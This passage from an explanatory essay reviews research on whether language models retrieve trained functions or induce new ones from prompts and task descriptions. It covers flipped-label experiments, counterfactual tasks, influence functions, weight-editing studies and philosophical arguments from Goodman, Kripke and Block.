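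Two scores that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of competition. The researchers also measured the intensity of competition, defined as the loss in one ability divided by the gain in the other. If recognition gains two points while learning loses four, the intensity is 2. Models with a higher average intensity tended to be worse at in-context learning by the end of pretraining (correlation −0.59).

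In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, competition began earlier in larger models but was generally less intense. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity for both abilities. Among models of similar size, those trained on more data showed competition later, though they also differed in other ways. The delay resembles what happens in small transformers, where memorisation comes later when there is more to memorise.

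### Labels that contradict habit

After training, only the prompt can change which process runs. A prompt can contradict what the model learned in training by flipping the labels in the demonstrations, so that every positive review is marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". Unlike random labels, flipped labels follow a consistent rule. A model that applies this rule to new reviews will score far below 50% against the true labels, while a model that ignores it will score well above 50%.

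*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that a model's response to flipped labels in the prompt's examples depended on its size. Small models largely kept to the labels' usual meanings, whereas large models' accuracy, measured against the unflipped labels, fell well below 50%. The GPT-3 models it tested were in between, with accuracy falling only to the level of guessing even when all the labels were flipped.

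*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reports that none ever overrode the usual meanings. But the paper counted an answer as an override only if it matched both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible when there are two labels. The accuracy figures are more informative. The tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion) judged 92.5% of short film reviews correctly after eight ordinary demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones, so in the second case it followed the flipped rule on the other 52.6%.

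So the demonstrations had a large effect, but the model had not adopted the new rule. A single flipped demonstration lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. More flipped demonstrations might have lowered it further. The prompt also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG" and never mentioned the swap, so the task description supported the old meanings of the labels, which the examples contradicted.

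On a different task, judging whether two questions meant the same thing, the same Llama model got 40.6% right with no demonstrations and 71.6% right with eight whose labels were all flipped. The examples apparently helped it do the ordinary task without making it adopt their wrong labels.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about small models. Its models had only about 1 billion weights, and some were not transformers, yet all scored higher under the flipped rule when given flipped demonstrations. However, a model without demonstrations uses the ordinary meanings and so starts with a low score under that rule, which it can raise a lot just by becoming uncertain. The two studies are compatible if flipped examples weaken small models' tendency to use the ordinary meanings without fully replacing it.

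Even a complete switch would be only moderate evidence for induction, because the model could be combining two familiar steps, judging the review and swapping the labels.

### Instructions that contradict habit

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that conflict with the conventions of post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. One task is to give ten pieces of advice without using a list or separate paragraphs. Another is to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five wrong. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Other language models grade the answers, and in a check their grades agreed with human grades 98% of the time.

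OpenAI's o3 had the highest English score, 75.7%, followed by its smaller relative o3-mini and then GPT-5 with 73.7%. Models that reason in writing before they answer generally did better. The English scores of two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights show that this depended on the type of question:

| Question type | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Give some wrong answers on purpose | 58.4% | 21.9% |
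| Avoid the usual format | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Include deliberate errors in the text | 56.6% | 35.7% |
| Write code without comments | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| Notice that no option is correct | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| All eight types | 54.2% | 40.3% |

*Inverse IFEval* explains the gap by saying that written reasoning lets a model reflect on its habits before it answers. That fits the first three rows, but the two versions were also trained differently, which could account for some of the gap. The fifth row is less relevant to task descriptions because the model should point out that the question offers only wrong options, although no instruction tells it to.

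Qwen3 without written reasoning ranked fifth of 15 models on IFEval, a test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on the inverse version. A model that follows familiar instructions well may therefore still do poorly on unusual ones. We would expect this if a request for advice strongly favours the function "write a list" and the words "no lists" don't always outweigh it.

The results are weaker evidence about whether models can work out new functions. Any of these models can write a paragraph, so their difficulty with lists probably lies in selecting a function. Getting exactly five answers wrong also requires counting, and models may miscount when applying the function. The newest models in this test date from mid-2025, so the scores can't be used to estimate how the frontier models of late 2026 would perform.

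### From toy tasks to natural language

The thresholds found in small transformers can't be converted into thresholds for language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. For example, "give the antonym" and "give the antonym of each word in this list" might be one task or two. In most of these experiments, the toy tasks were also equally common, unlike tasks in ordinary text. If the amount of data per task determines whether a model memorises or generalises, as Yan and colleagues concluded, one language model could memorise common tasks and generalise on rare ones.

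The fading of in-context learning may carry over even less well. It occurs when a network is trained on more and more data from a fixed list of tasks. In Cagnetta and Christensen's formula, the error from incomplete memorisation is proportional to the number of tasks divided by the amount of data. If the number of tasks keeps growing with the amount of text, the model may never finish memorising them. Repeated training on a narrow set of instructions is closer to the toy setting and might be more likely to cause fading.

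Model size seems to have opposite effects in different settings. Wider toy networks memorised more, while Pan and colleagues found that larger language models learned more from demonstrations. This may be because even a tiny network can learn to count symbols, which leaves any extra capacity free for memorising. Working out a new mapping in natural language may need a general procedure that only larger models have the capacity to learn.

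The closest parallel for task descriptions comes from Zhang, Wang and Charton, who trained small transformers to follow written replacement rules. The models abruptly began to apply new rules when trained on around 400 rules, so descriptions can have a diversity threshold too. But the models must have learned something different from counting or ridge regression, which estimate a function from data in the prompt. A rule such as "ab → q" comes with no such data, so the models had to learn what the notation meant and how to apply it to any string.

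## How the question relates to memorisation and generalisation

A model can generalise to a new input, by applying a rule such as "ab → q" to a string it has never seen, or to a new function, by applying a rule it has never practised. Zhang, Wang and Charton's transformers did both once they had trained on enough rules. The two don't always go together, though, and people often confuse them when arguing about language models.

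The retrieval and induction views disagree about where a function came from, whereas "memorisation" and "generalisation" usually describe how a function handles its inputs. Either the model has stored an output for each input or it computes the output. All four combinations are possible:

| | Function acquired in training | Function worked out from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | "Name the capital of Norway" gives "Oslo" | The prompt sorts countries by a new rule about their capitals, so the model needs "Oslo" to sort Norway |
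| Computed outputs | "Add 4,718 and 2,956" gives 7,674 | The endings defined in the prompt give "wug-or-nak" |

As an example of the top right case, suppose a prompt contains Norway → blick, Canada → blick, France → dax and Japan → dax. The rule is that a country is "blick" if its capital begins with a vowel (Oslo, Ottawa) and "dax" if it doesn't (Paris, Tokyo). A model that infers this rule will label Turkey "blick", because its capital is Ankara. The model can't have learned the rule in training, because the labels had no such meaning there. To apply it, though, the model needs to have memorised each country's capital, and it will have to guess the label for any country whose capital it hasn't learned.

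A model that learned addition properly in training can add numbers that nobody has added before. So evidence that a model retrieved a function is not evidence that it memorised the answers, and correct answers to new questions do not show that it worked out a new function. The usual machine learning test, on questions held out of training, measures only whether the model can handle new inputs to a task it already knows.

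### Three levels of memorisation

*SoK*, a survey by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), defines memorisation roughly as learning that involves little generalisation. Repeating a fact from the training data requires no generalisation, imitating a person's writing style requires some, and writing a new story requires a lot. The survey acknowledges that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation. Asking what exactly the model has stored helps clarify the dispute about task descriptions.

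A language model may have stored **text**, which it can reproduce word for word. It may have stored **answers to items**, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which it can express in many sentences. Or it may have stored **whole tasks**, meaning functions it can apply to inputs it has never seen.

The retrieval view requires only that a model has stored tasks. The memorising predictor of Raventós and colleagues also stored only tasks, since it could apply each of its linear functions to any input. Reciting famous speeches shows that a model stores text, but is very little evidence of how it finds antonyms.

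### Tracing answers to the training data

One way to find out whether a model memorised its answers is to look for them in its training data. But an answer may be there without having had any effect on the model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated how much each document contributed to an answer. The direct method would be to retrain the model without the document, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They approximated the result with an influence function:

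influence of document d = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Here ∇f describes how the log-probability of the answer responds to small changes in the weights, and ∇L(d) describes how the model's error on document d responds to the same changes. H is the curvature of the training error, which accounts for that error being more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. A document scores highly if counting it more heavily in training would have made the answer more probable.

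Ruis and colleagues computed these scores for 5 million pretraining documents and two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The researchers then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for its answer. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Elsewhere in the sample, they did find answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that were not among the most influential.

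The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. The slope of a line through (1, 2) and (3, 8), for example, is (8 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 3. Documents with this formula, or with computer code for it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, a pattern that was absent for most factual questions.

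Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval", but they mean the retrieval of answers. Their study is about how the models handle inputs. The obvious reading is that the models learned the slope function from documents about slopes and then applied it to new numbers, which is what the retrieval view would predict.

The sample covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums. They also left out fine-tuning and treated the attention layers as fixed. Treating attention as fixed is a serious limitation here, because a task description affects the answer through attention.

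Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used a counting method that needs less computation. They matched related phrases in a task's questions and answers, and counted how often each pair occurred together in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. If a question phrase occurs 1,000 times and the answer phrase shares a document with it 600 times, the estimated probability of the answer phrase given the question phrase is 0.6. They then checked whether the model's probabilities rose and fell with these estimates.

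The rank correlation exceeded 0.35 for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and grew with model size, but it was not significant for translation or school maths problems. Larger models also produced more pairs of phrases in their translations that never occurred together in the training text. Translation was Reynolds and McDonell's main example of an ability that a prompt merely locates, so it seems to be a good example of a function that a model learns in training but doesn't perform by looking up stored pairs. The maths result is weaker evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

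Like Ruis and colleagues, Wang and colleagues mainly studied how models handle inputs, but one of their experiments also concerns task descriptions. They had GPT-4o rewrite instructions with phrases that were either more common or rarer in the training text. A tuned OLMo model with 7 billion weights answered 29% of the trivia questions correctly with the common wording and 10% with the rare wording. On maths problems, it did slightly better with the rare wording, at 7.9% against 6.3%.

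The trivia result is what we would expect if familiar wording helps a model find what it has stored. However, the experiment measured how common the phrases were, not how often they appeared with the task, and one wording may have been clearer than the other. The reported results also cover only one wording of each kind per task, and a tuned Pythia model scored almost the same on trivia with both (23.5% and 23.2%).

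### Separating recitation from computation in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised text from more general abilities by editing a model's weights. Their method relies on curvature, which describes how much the model's error increases when its weights move slightly in a given direction. If many inputs depend on that direction, the error increases for all of them, so the average curvature over a large sample of text is high. The average is low when only one memorised passage depends on the direction, because the error hardly changes for any other text.

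The researchers removed the flatter directions from the feed-forward weights in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 (7 billion). To test recitation, they used passages that the model had previously continued word for word for 48 tokens, as well as famous quotations. The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores on different kinds of test:

| Test | Share of original score |
|---|---|
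| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

So reciting text and reasoning about it depend largely on different parts of these weights. The losses also varied among facts. The score for naming companies' chief executives, one of the rarest relations in the training data, fell by 78%, while the score for countries' largest cities changed by only a few points.

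Arithmetic doesn't fit neatly into the table of four cases. In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original but finished with "20 + 80 + 160 = 220", when the correct total is 260. A model of this size may have memorised many small sums, in which case part of what looks like computation is lookup. But the edit might instead have damaged a precise mechanism for arithmetic that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

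The tests also included an invented language similar to pig Latin, whose rules were given in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues report that the edited model did very well compared with the original on tasks other than maths and recalling facts. This suggests that following stated rules doesn't depend much on the weights that support recitation, but it leaves open where the function came from.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

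Tests that change the rule of a familiar task address the question of origin more directly. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks and stated the new rules in words. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 14 + 7 = 22, because 4 + 7 makes one nine to carry and two left over. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9.

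The drop varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of ordinary Python programs, but only 24.8% when it had to assume that lists count from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, premises that contradicted common sense lowered its score only from 98.8% to 82.7%. It also did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual rules.

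Those models are now very old. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested newer ones on a small programming language whose formal rules they included in the prompt. The models had to work out the final values of the variables. In one version the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. In another they replaced the familiar symbols with characters from an ancient script. The results for 162 short programs, using one of their two ways of writing the rules, included these:

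| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion), with written steps | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The most informative comparison is between swapped meanings and new symbols. In both versions, a model has to get the meanings from the prompt, but only swapped symbols have an old meaning that can interfere. Llama scored 56% with new symbols, so it could often follow a stated rule. It scored 3% with swapped ones, which suggests that it nearly always used the old meaning of "+".

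Some recent models have almost no trouble with altered rules. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave models an alphabet in scrambled order and an example of a change to a string of letters, then asked them to make the same change to another string. If the order begins m, q, a, t, z, then extending "m q a" gives "m q a t". GPT-5.4 got 99.2% right when the letters in a string were neighbours in the scrambled alphabet and 97.3% when they were two places apart. GLM-5.3 got 58.7% and 29.5%. But all the problems used a single scrambled order from an earlier benchmark, so some of the models may have seen it in training.

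High scores on altered tasks don't prove that a model worked out a new function. It may have a stored addition function that takes the base as an input, much as Chollet's stored program took "Shakespeare". Failure might seem more conclusive, since a model that can't add in base 9 apparently has only the base-10 function.

### "It fails when the rule is changed, so it was only retrieving"

Written out in full, this argument has four premises and a conclusion:

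1. The model does well on the familiar task and badly on the altered one.
2. It understood the altered rule.
3. The altered task is no harder to carry out.
4. A model that could work out functions from a prompt would then do equally well on both tasks.
5. Therefore, the model was only retrieving.

Many models do badly when the task is changed, but often this only means that they do less well than before. In most of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the models still did better than chance after the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows hardly any failure on short programs, and the same is true of GPT-5.4 on scrambled alphabets.

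Good experiments check separately whether the model understood the rule. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which number comes next in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. Thimmaiah and colleagues had models match formal rules with plain descriptions, and most models did so almost perfectly. So misunderstanding can't explain most of the drop in performance in those tests. It could matter more when the change is easy to miss. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to the conditions of school problems, and the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini often fell by more than 60%. The paper considers whether models take such changes for typos. If they do, they are answering the question they infer was intended.

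The weakest premise seems to be that the altered task is as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and give the example of finding a note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Gemma-2 apparently did something similar with base-8 sums, going through base 10. Extra steps give a model more chances to make a mistake, even if it interprets the rule correctly.

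The dispute over scrambled alphabets was about whether models fail to find a rule or fail to carry it out. Long and colleagues recount that Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with altered alphabets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports that the models could generally name the next letter in such an alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that language models can solve these problems too. Their models did better when they could run code for operations such as counting. If counting was the obstacle, the models had found the rule but failed to carry it out.

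Altered questions can also contain a hidden extra step. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a change, but did less than half as well when they first had to infer a hidden value from what the program had actually done. Sometimes a model may also know what to do but be unable to express it. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) set the same 80 programming problems in mainstream languages, where models reached 100%, and in five obscure ones, where the best score was 11.2%. In the most obscure languages, the main problem was code that didn't compile rather than faulty logic.

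Difficulty explains only some of the errors. On machine-generated programs of around 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 69% with the usual symbols, so length alone causes many errors. But swapping the symbols' meanings lowered its score to 26% on programs of the same length. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tried to make the task easier by asking only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it would break. Open coding models still did especially poorly with altered symbols. However, even a short answer can require a long calculation, since a model may have to follow a variable through many lines to notice a division by zero.

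The wrong answers would often be more informative than the score. If a model gives 21 as the answer to 14 + 7 in base 9, it has probably added in base 10. If it gives 23, it has more likely made a mistake while adding in base 9.

A model that could work out functions might still do worse on unfamiliar ones, since people can work out what an unfamiliar rule requires yet make more mistakes with it when they are in a hurry. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse on altered tasks in a fixed time, but expect them to succeed given long enough to think. The evidence from scrambled alphabets is mixed. Lewis and Mitchell found that people did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but Long and colleagues cite an earlier human score of only 51.5% for strings whose letters are two places apart. That score shows that people find the task hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes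 from the scrambling.

Practice makes the familiar version of a task more reliable, so we should expect even someone with a fully general ability to do somewhat worse on an unfamiliar version. Whether help closes that gap is more informative than the gap itself. When Wu and colleagues added 16 worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base 8 it reached 99.9%. The weights hadn't changed, so they must already have contained most of what GPT-4 needed for these sums, but the description alone had not been enough to make GPT-4 use it. Llama's results with swapped symbols suggest that a gap may also arise because a model can follow a new rule but fails to suppress the old one.

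**Whether "only retrieving" follows.** If all four premises are true of a model, its failure shows that it didn't carry out the new function on this occasion, and makes it likely that it does ordinary sums with a function tied to base 10. It may still be able to work out other functions from other prompts. It also hasn't necessarily memorised any answers, since the base-10 function behind its error may give the right answer for every pair of numbers in base 10.

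## Whether the distinction marks a real difference

A sceptic might think that nobody can settle where an induced function comes from because retrieval and induction are one process under two names. This deflationary argument runs as follows:

1. Retrieval is Bayesian inference over the tasks a model stored in training.
2. Induction is the same inference over a wider space of functions, some of them absent from training.
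3. Two inferences that follow the same rule and use the same prompt can differ only in the prior, which is the probability of each function before the prompt.
4. Therefore, retrieval and induction differ only in the prior.

The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues fit this argument well. Their memorising predictor and ridge regression both follow from Bayes' rule, as do the versions in between, which spread some probability around each training task. Take the earlier example, in which training contained slopes of −1 and 2, the prompt shows a slope of 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. If the prior has a bell-shaped spread around each stored slope, the estimates are:

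| Standard deviation of the spread | Estimate after 16 examples | Estimate after 1,600 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The predictors differ from row to row only in the spread of the prior, so a deflationist can fairly ask where retrieval turns into induction. The best answer is as soon as the spread is above zero, because a prompt can lead a predictor to a new function only if the prior has some spread. With none, the estimate stays at 2 forever, while even a narrow spread lets it eventually approach 1.

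According to Dherin and colleagues, Xie and colleagues argue that prompts work by Bayesian conditioning "rather than true learning". A deflationist would reject the contrast, because a Bayesian learner learns by updating probabilities on evidence.

The argument is weaker for task descriptions. With demonstrations, Bayes' rule extends easily to a function that was absent from training, because a model could in principle run the function on the example inputs and compare the results with the example answers. A description includes no answers to compare, so applying the rule requires the probability that someone would use this wording for this task. For "swap the first and third letters, then double the word if it starts with a vowel", training may have contained neither the wording nor the task. To assign that probability, a model must already be able to work out which task the words describe,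 which is the ability in dispute. Calling induction from descriptions "the same inference over a wider space" therefore assumes most of what needs explaining.

### The same result from different mechanisms

Even where the deflationary argument succeeds, it concerns only the result of a computation. Two people can both answer 7 × 8 correctly, one from memory and the other by adding up eight 7s. If both forgot their times tables, only the first would be unable to answer. Similarly, a memorising predictor needs a list of the training tasks, while ridge regression solves an equation without one.

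Yan and colleagues' double dissociation is evidence against a single mechanism for familiar and novel tasks in their small transformers. But the model as a whole could still be carrying out one Bayesian inference, with one part handling the few very common tasks and another handling the rest.

The same mechanism can produce both retrieval and generalisation. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, a circuit that averages over the whole sequence could either retrieve chains seen in training or generalise to new ones.

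Whether retrieval and induction count as the same depends on what we want to predict. The Bayesian description may be enough to predict a model's answers to ordinary prompts, but we can't use it to predict what happens when someone edits the weights, or the order in which a network acquires its abilities. Yan and colleagues didn't run their suppression test on pretrained language models, so the deflationary claim about mechanism is still open for those models.

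### A context as a change of weights

A theorem about transformers might seem to support induction. If reading a prompt has the same effect as changing the model's weights, following an instruction looks like a brief course of training. Dherin and colleagues proved that the effects are exactly the same. In the simplest version of a block, let A(x) be the attention layer's output for the query x alone, let A(C, x) be its output when the context C comes first, and let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer. Then

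T_W(C, x) = T_{W+ΔW}(x), where ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The change ΔW is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same row. This means ΔW has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). For the query "hot", let attention give (1, 1) without the instruction and (3, 1) with it.

1. With the instruction, W turns (3, 1) into (5, 10). Without it, W turns (1, 1) into (3, 4).
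2. The instruction has added (2, 0) to the attention output, and W turns this into (2, 6).
3. Multiplying the column (2, 6) by the row (1, 1) and dividing by 2, the squared length of (1, 1), gives a ΔW with the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3).
4. The new matrix, W + ΔW, has the rows (2, 3) and (6, 4). It turns (1, 1) into (5, 10), the same result as with the instruction.

If attention gives (1, −1) for the query "big" without the instruction, the old and new matrices both turn this into (−1, 2). The weight change that reproduces the instruction's effect on "hot" has no effect on "big", because the attention outputs for the two queries are at right angles. In general each query needs its own change, so ΔW re-expresses the value of the induced function f_C for one input, not the function itself.

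Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single change that would work for every query. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear functions, they fitted such a change to as many as 100 queries, and it closely matched the context's effect on new queries too.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to every position in the text and to more realistic blocks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the designs behind Gemma and Llama. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues also tested it with a real instruction, asking Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and changed the weights afresh for every token, the models gave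 almost exactly the same probabilities as they had with the prompt.

To compute the weight changes, however, Goldwaser and colleagues first ran the original model on the full prompt and recorded the result at every layer. They then solved for weights that would reproduce those results. Because the method starts from the results of processing an instruction, it can't explain how the model produces them. Infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output. The researchers chose rank-one changes spread over all the layers because these are small and easier to interpret.

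The theorem can't be evidence for one view of task descriptions over the other. Evidence supports one view over another only if it is more probable on that view, and the formula holds for any prompt and any weights (provided that A(x) isn't zero), so its probability is 1 whether the model retrieves or induces.

As the model reads more of the context, the successive weight changes take the form of gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. This is also weaker evidence for induction than it sounds because, as Dherin and colleagues point out, any sequence of changes added to the weights can be written in this form by choosing a suitable measure of error.

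Their experiments are more informative, because the results could have turned out differently. In a transformer trained on linear functions, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning it on the same examples. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, the implied changes did not converge as the context grew, although the theorem still held. These results suggest that the transformer was fitting the examples. The comparison with fine-tuning would be harder to make for a task description, which contains no answers to fine-tune on.

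The theorem also doesn't show that models learn from prompts in Min's sense, which requires the weights to change. Dherin and colleagues stress that the equivalent computation "is never performed on the hardware".

### Many functions fit the same answers

Both views assume that there is a fact about which function a model induced, but any finite set of answers fits many functions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour. An object is "grue" if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

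In his arithmetic version, Saul Kripke defined "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past sums fit quus as well as plus.

Prompts with examples have the same problem. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model might answer "3+5=" with 9, one more than the sum, or with 7, one more than twice the first number. Another example could separate these two functions but would leave countless others. Under Bayes' rule, examples don't change the relative probabilities of functions that fit them equally well. If the prior makes plus a million times as probable as quus, plus will still be a million times as probable after a billion small sums. The deflationist is right that the prior separates retrieval from induction, but the prior also determines what a model does in every case that the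 examples leave open.

Naming the function in a description does not by itself solve the problem. "Add the two numbers" rules out quus only if "add" means addition, and the model learned that word from a finite amount of text that fits both addition and quus.

One answer is that the weights fix the function. For a given prompt, f_C has a definite value for every input that fits in the model's context, including inputs that nobody has tried. Kripke considered a similar answer for people and objected that what someone would do includes their mistakes. If a model adds 4,718 and 2,956 and gets 7,664, then on this account it has correctly carried out a function for which 7,664 is the right value. To call the answer a mistake, and to distinguish choosing the wrong function from applying the right one badly, we need some other way to say which function the model was carrying out.

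Evidence from inside the model can narrow the choice. When Ye and colleagues disabled six heads in Gemma-2, the model went back to ordinary addition, which supports "add, then add one" over a function with no separate addition step. A circuit that treated 56 and 57 alike would count against quus. Neither finding could rule out every alternative, because another component might interfere on untested inputs.

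On the retrieval view, the prompt selects a function the model has already stored. The model learned that function from a finite number of cases, so this view only moves the problem of choosing among functions that fit the same cases back to training. On the induction view, the model's procedure prefers some of the fitting functions to others, and that preference also came from training.

### Predicting correctly without stating the rule

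One way to find out which rule a model is following is to ask it, as *Beyond Prediction* did with 48 artificial rules. Each input had seven or eight attributes that could be low, medium or high, and only a few of them mattered. For example, the answer might be "yes" if the second attribute was high and the fifth was not. Other rules required at least one condition, or some minimum number, to hold. Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion weights received 100 or 200 labelled examples, then either labelled new inputs or stated the rule.

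The experimenters made sure that the examples fitted only one rule in the family that the study allowed, so ambiguity within that family couldn't explain the models' errors. Rules outside the family would also have fitted, such as a grue-like rule that changes after the last example. The examples identified the target rule because the experimenters had already limited the candidates, as a prior does for a model.

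The models labelled 67–83% of new inputs correctly. When the experimenters applied the models' stated rules, only 50–63% of the labels were correct, where guessing would give 50%. The stated rules gave wrong labels for about a third of the inputs that the models had labelled correctly. The models never listed exactly the right attributes, and on average they named nearly all the attributes as relevant. Asking them to reason step by step or to revise their rules didn't reliably help.

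So the stated rules were poor descriptions of what the models were doing. The models weren't applying the target rule either, since they got at least 17% of the labels wrong. They may have compared each new input with similar examples, which could give fairly good predictions without any rule. The study didn't examine the models' internal states, so it can't confirm this. A model might also represent a rule internally that it can't put into words.

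Some prompts combined the examples with a partial description. When the experimenters supplied the relevant attributes and their allowed values, the models correctly stated rules that required either all of the conditions or at least one of them in 81–100% of cases, but for these rules the supplied information was already the whole answer. The experimenters then added one wrong value to each condition. The success rate for rules that required at least one condition fell to 0–38%, although the examples still ruled out the extra values. The models apparently gave more weight to a slightly wrong description than to at least 100 correct examples.

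*Beyond Prediction* also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, to state rules. Its success rate at stating them rose from zero to 96%, but its accuracy at labelling new inputs fell from 64% to chance. Training on both tasks together gave 97% for stating rules and 98% for labelling. Stating a rule and applying it are therefore separate skills that a model can learn together. A model's account of its rule seems to be weak evidence of which function it induced, unless its training has linked the two.

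A task description gives the model the rule, so the model only has to apply it. When the experimenters gave the original models the target rule, the models were much more accurate on new inputs than the rules they had stated themselves. This suggests that models can follow descriptions, but it doesn't show whether they apply the stated rule by selecting a stored function or by working one out.

### Block's lookup table

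Some philosophers think that how a system produces its behaviour matters even when the behaviour is perfect. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that two systems could respond identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason rather than being clever.

Block's example is a machine that passes for intelligent in an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine always gives a sensible reply, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence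 of a toaster" and that the only intelligence on display is that of the programmers.

Nobody could build Block's machine, since by his rough estimate its list would contain 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. A critic might then require an intelligent system to avoid this explosion of stored cases, but Block answers that this concedes his point, since it is a requirement on internal processing.

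Block rejects another objection, that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, as a child's is. But if his lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun and put it in.

Block's machine stores answers, whereas the retrieval view requires only stored functions, a difference shown in the two-by-two table of origins and outputs. A language model that retrieves is therefore not always like the machine. Block's argument applies when the outputs are stored as well, for instance if a model repeats a pun from its training text.

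If a model worked out a new function from a description, Block's argument would give no reason to deny that it was intelligent, but wouldn't establish that it was. Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing but admits he can't say much about what that is.

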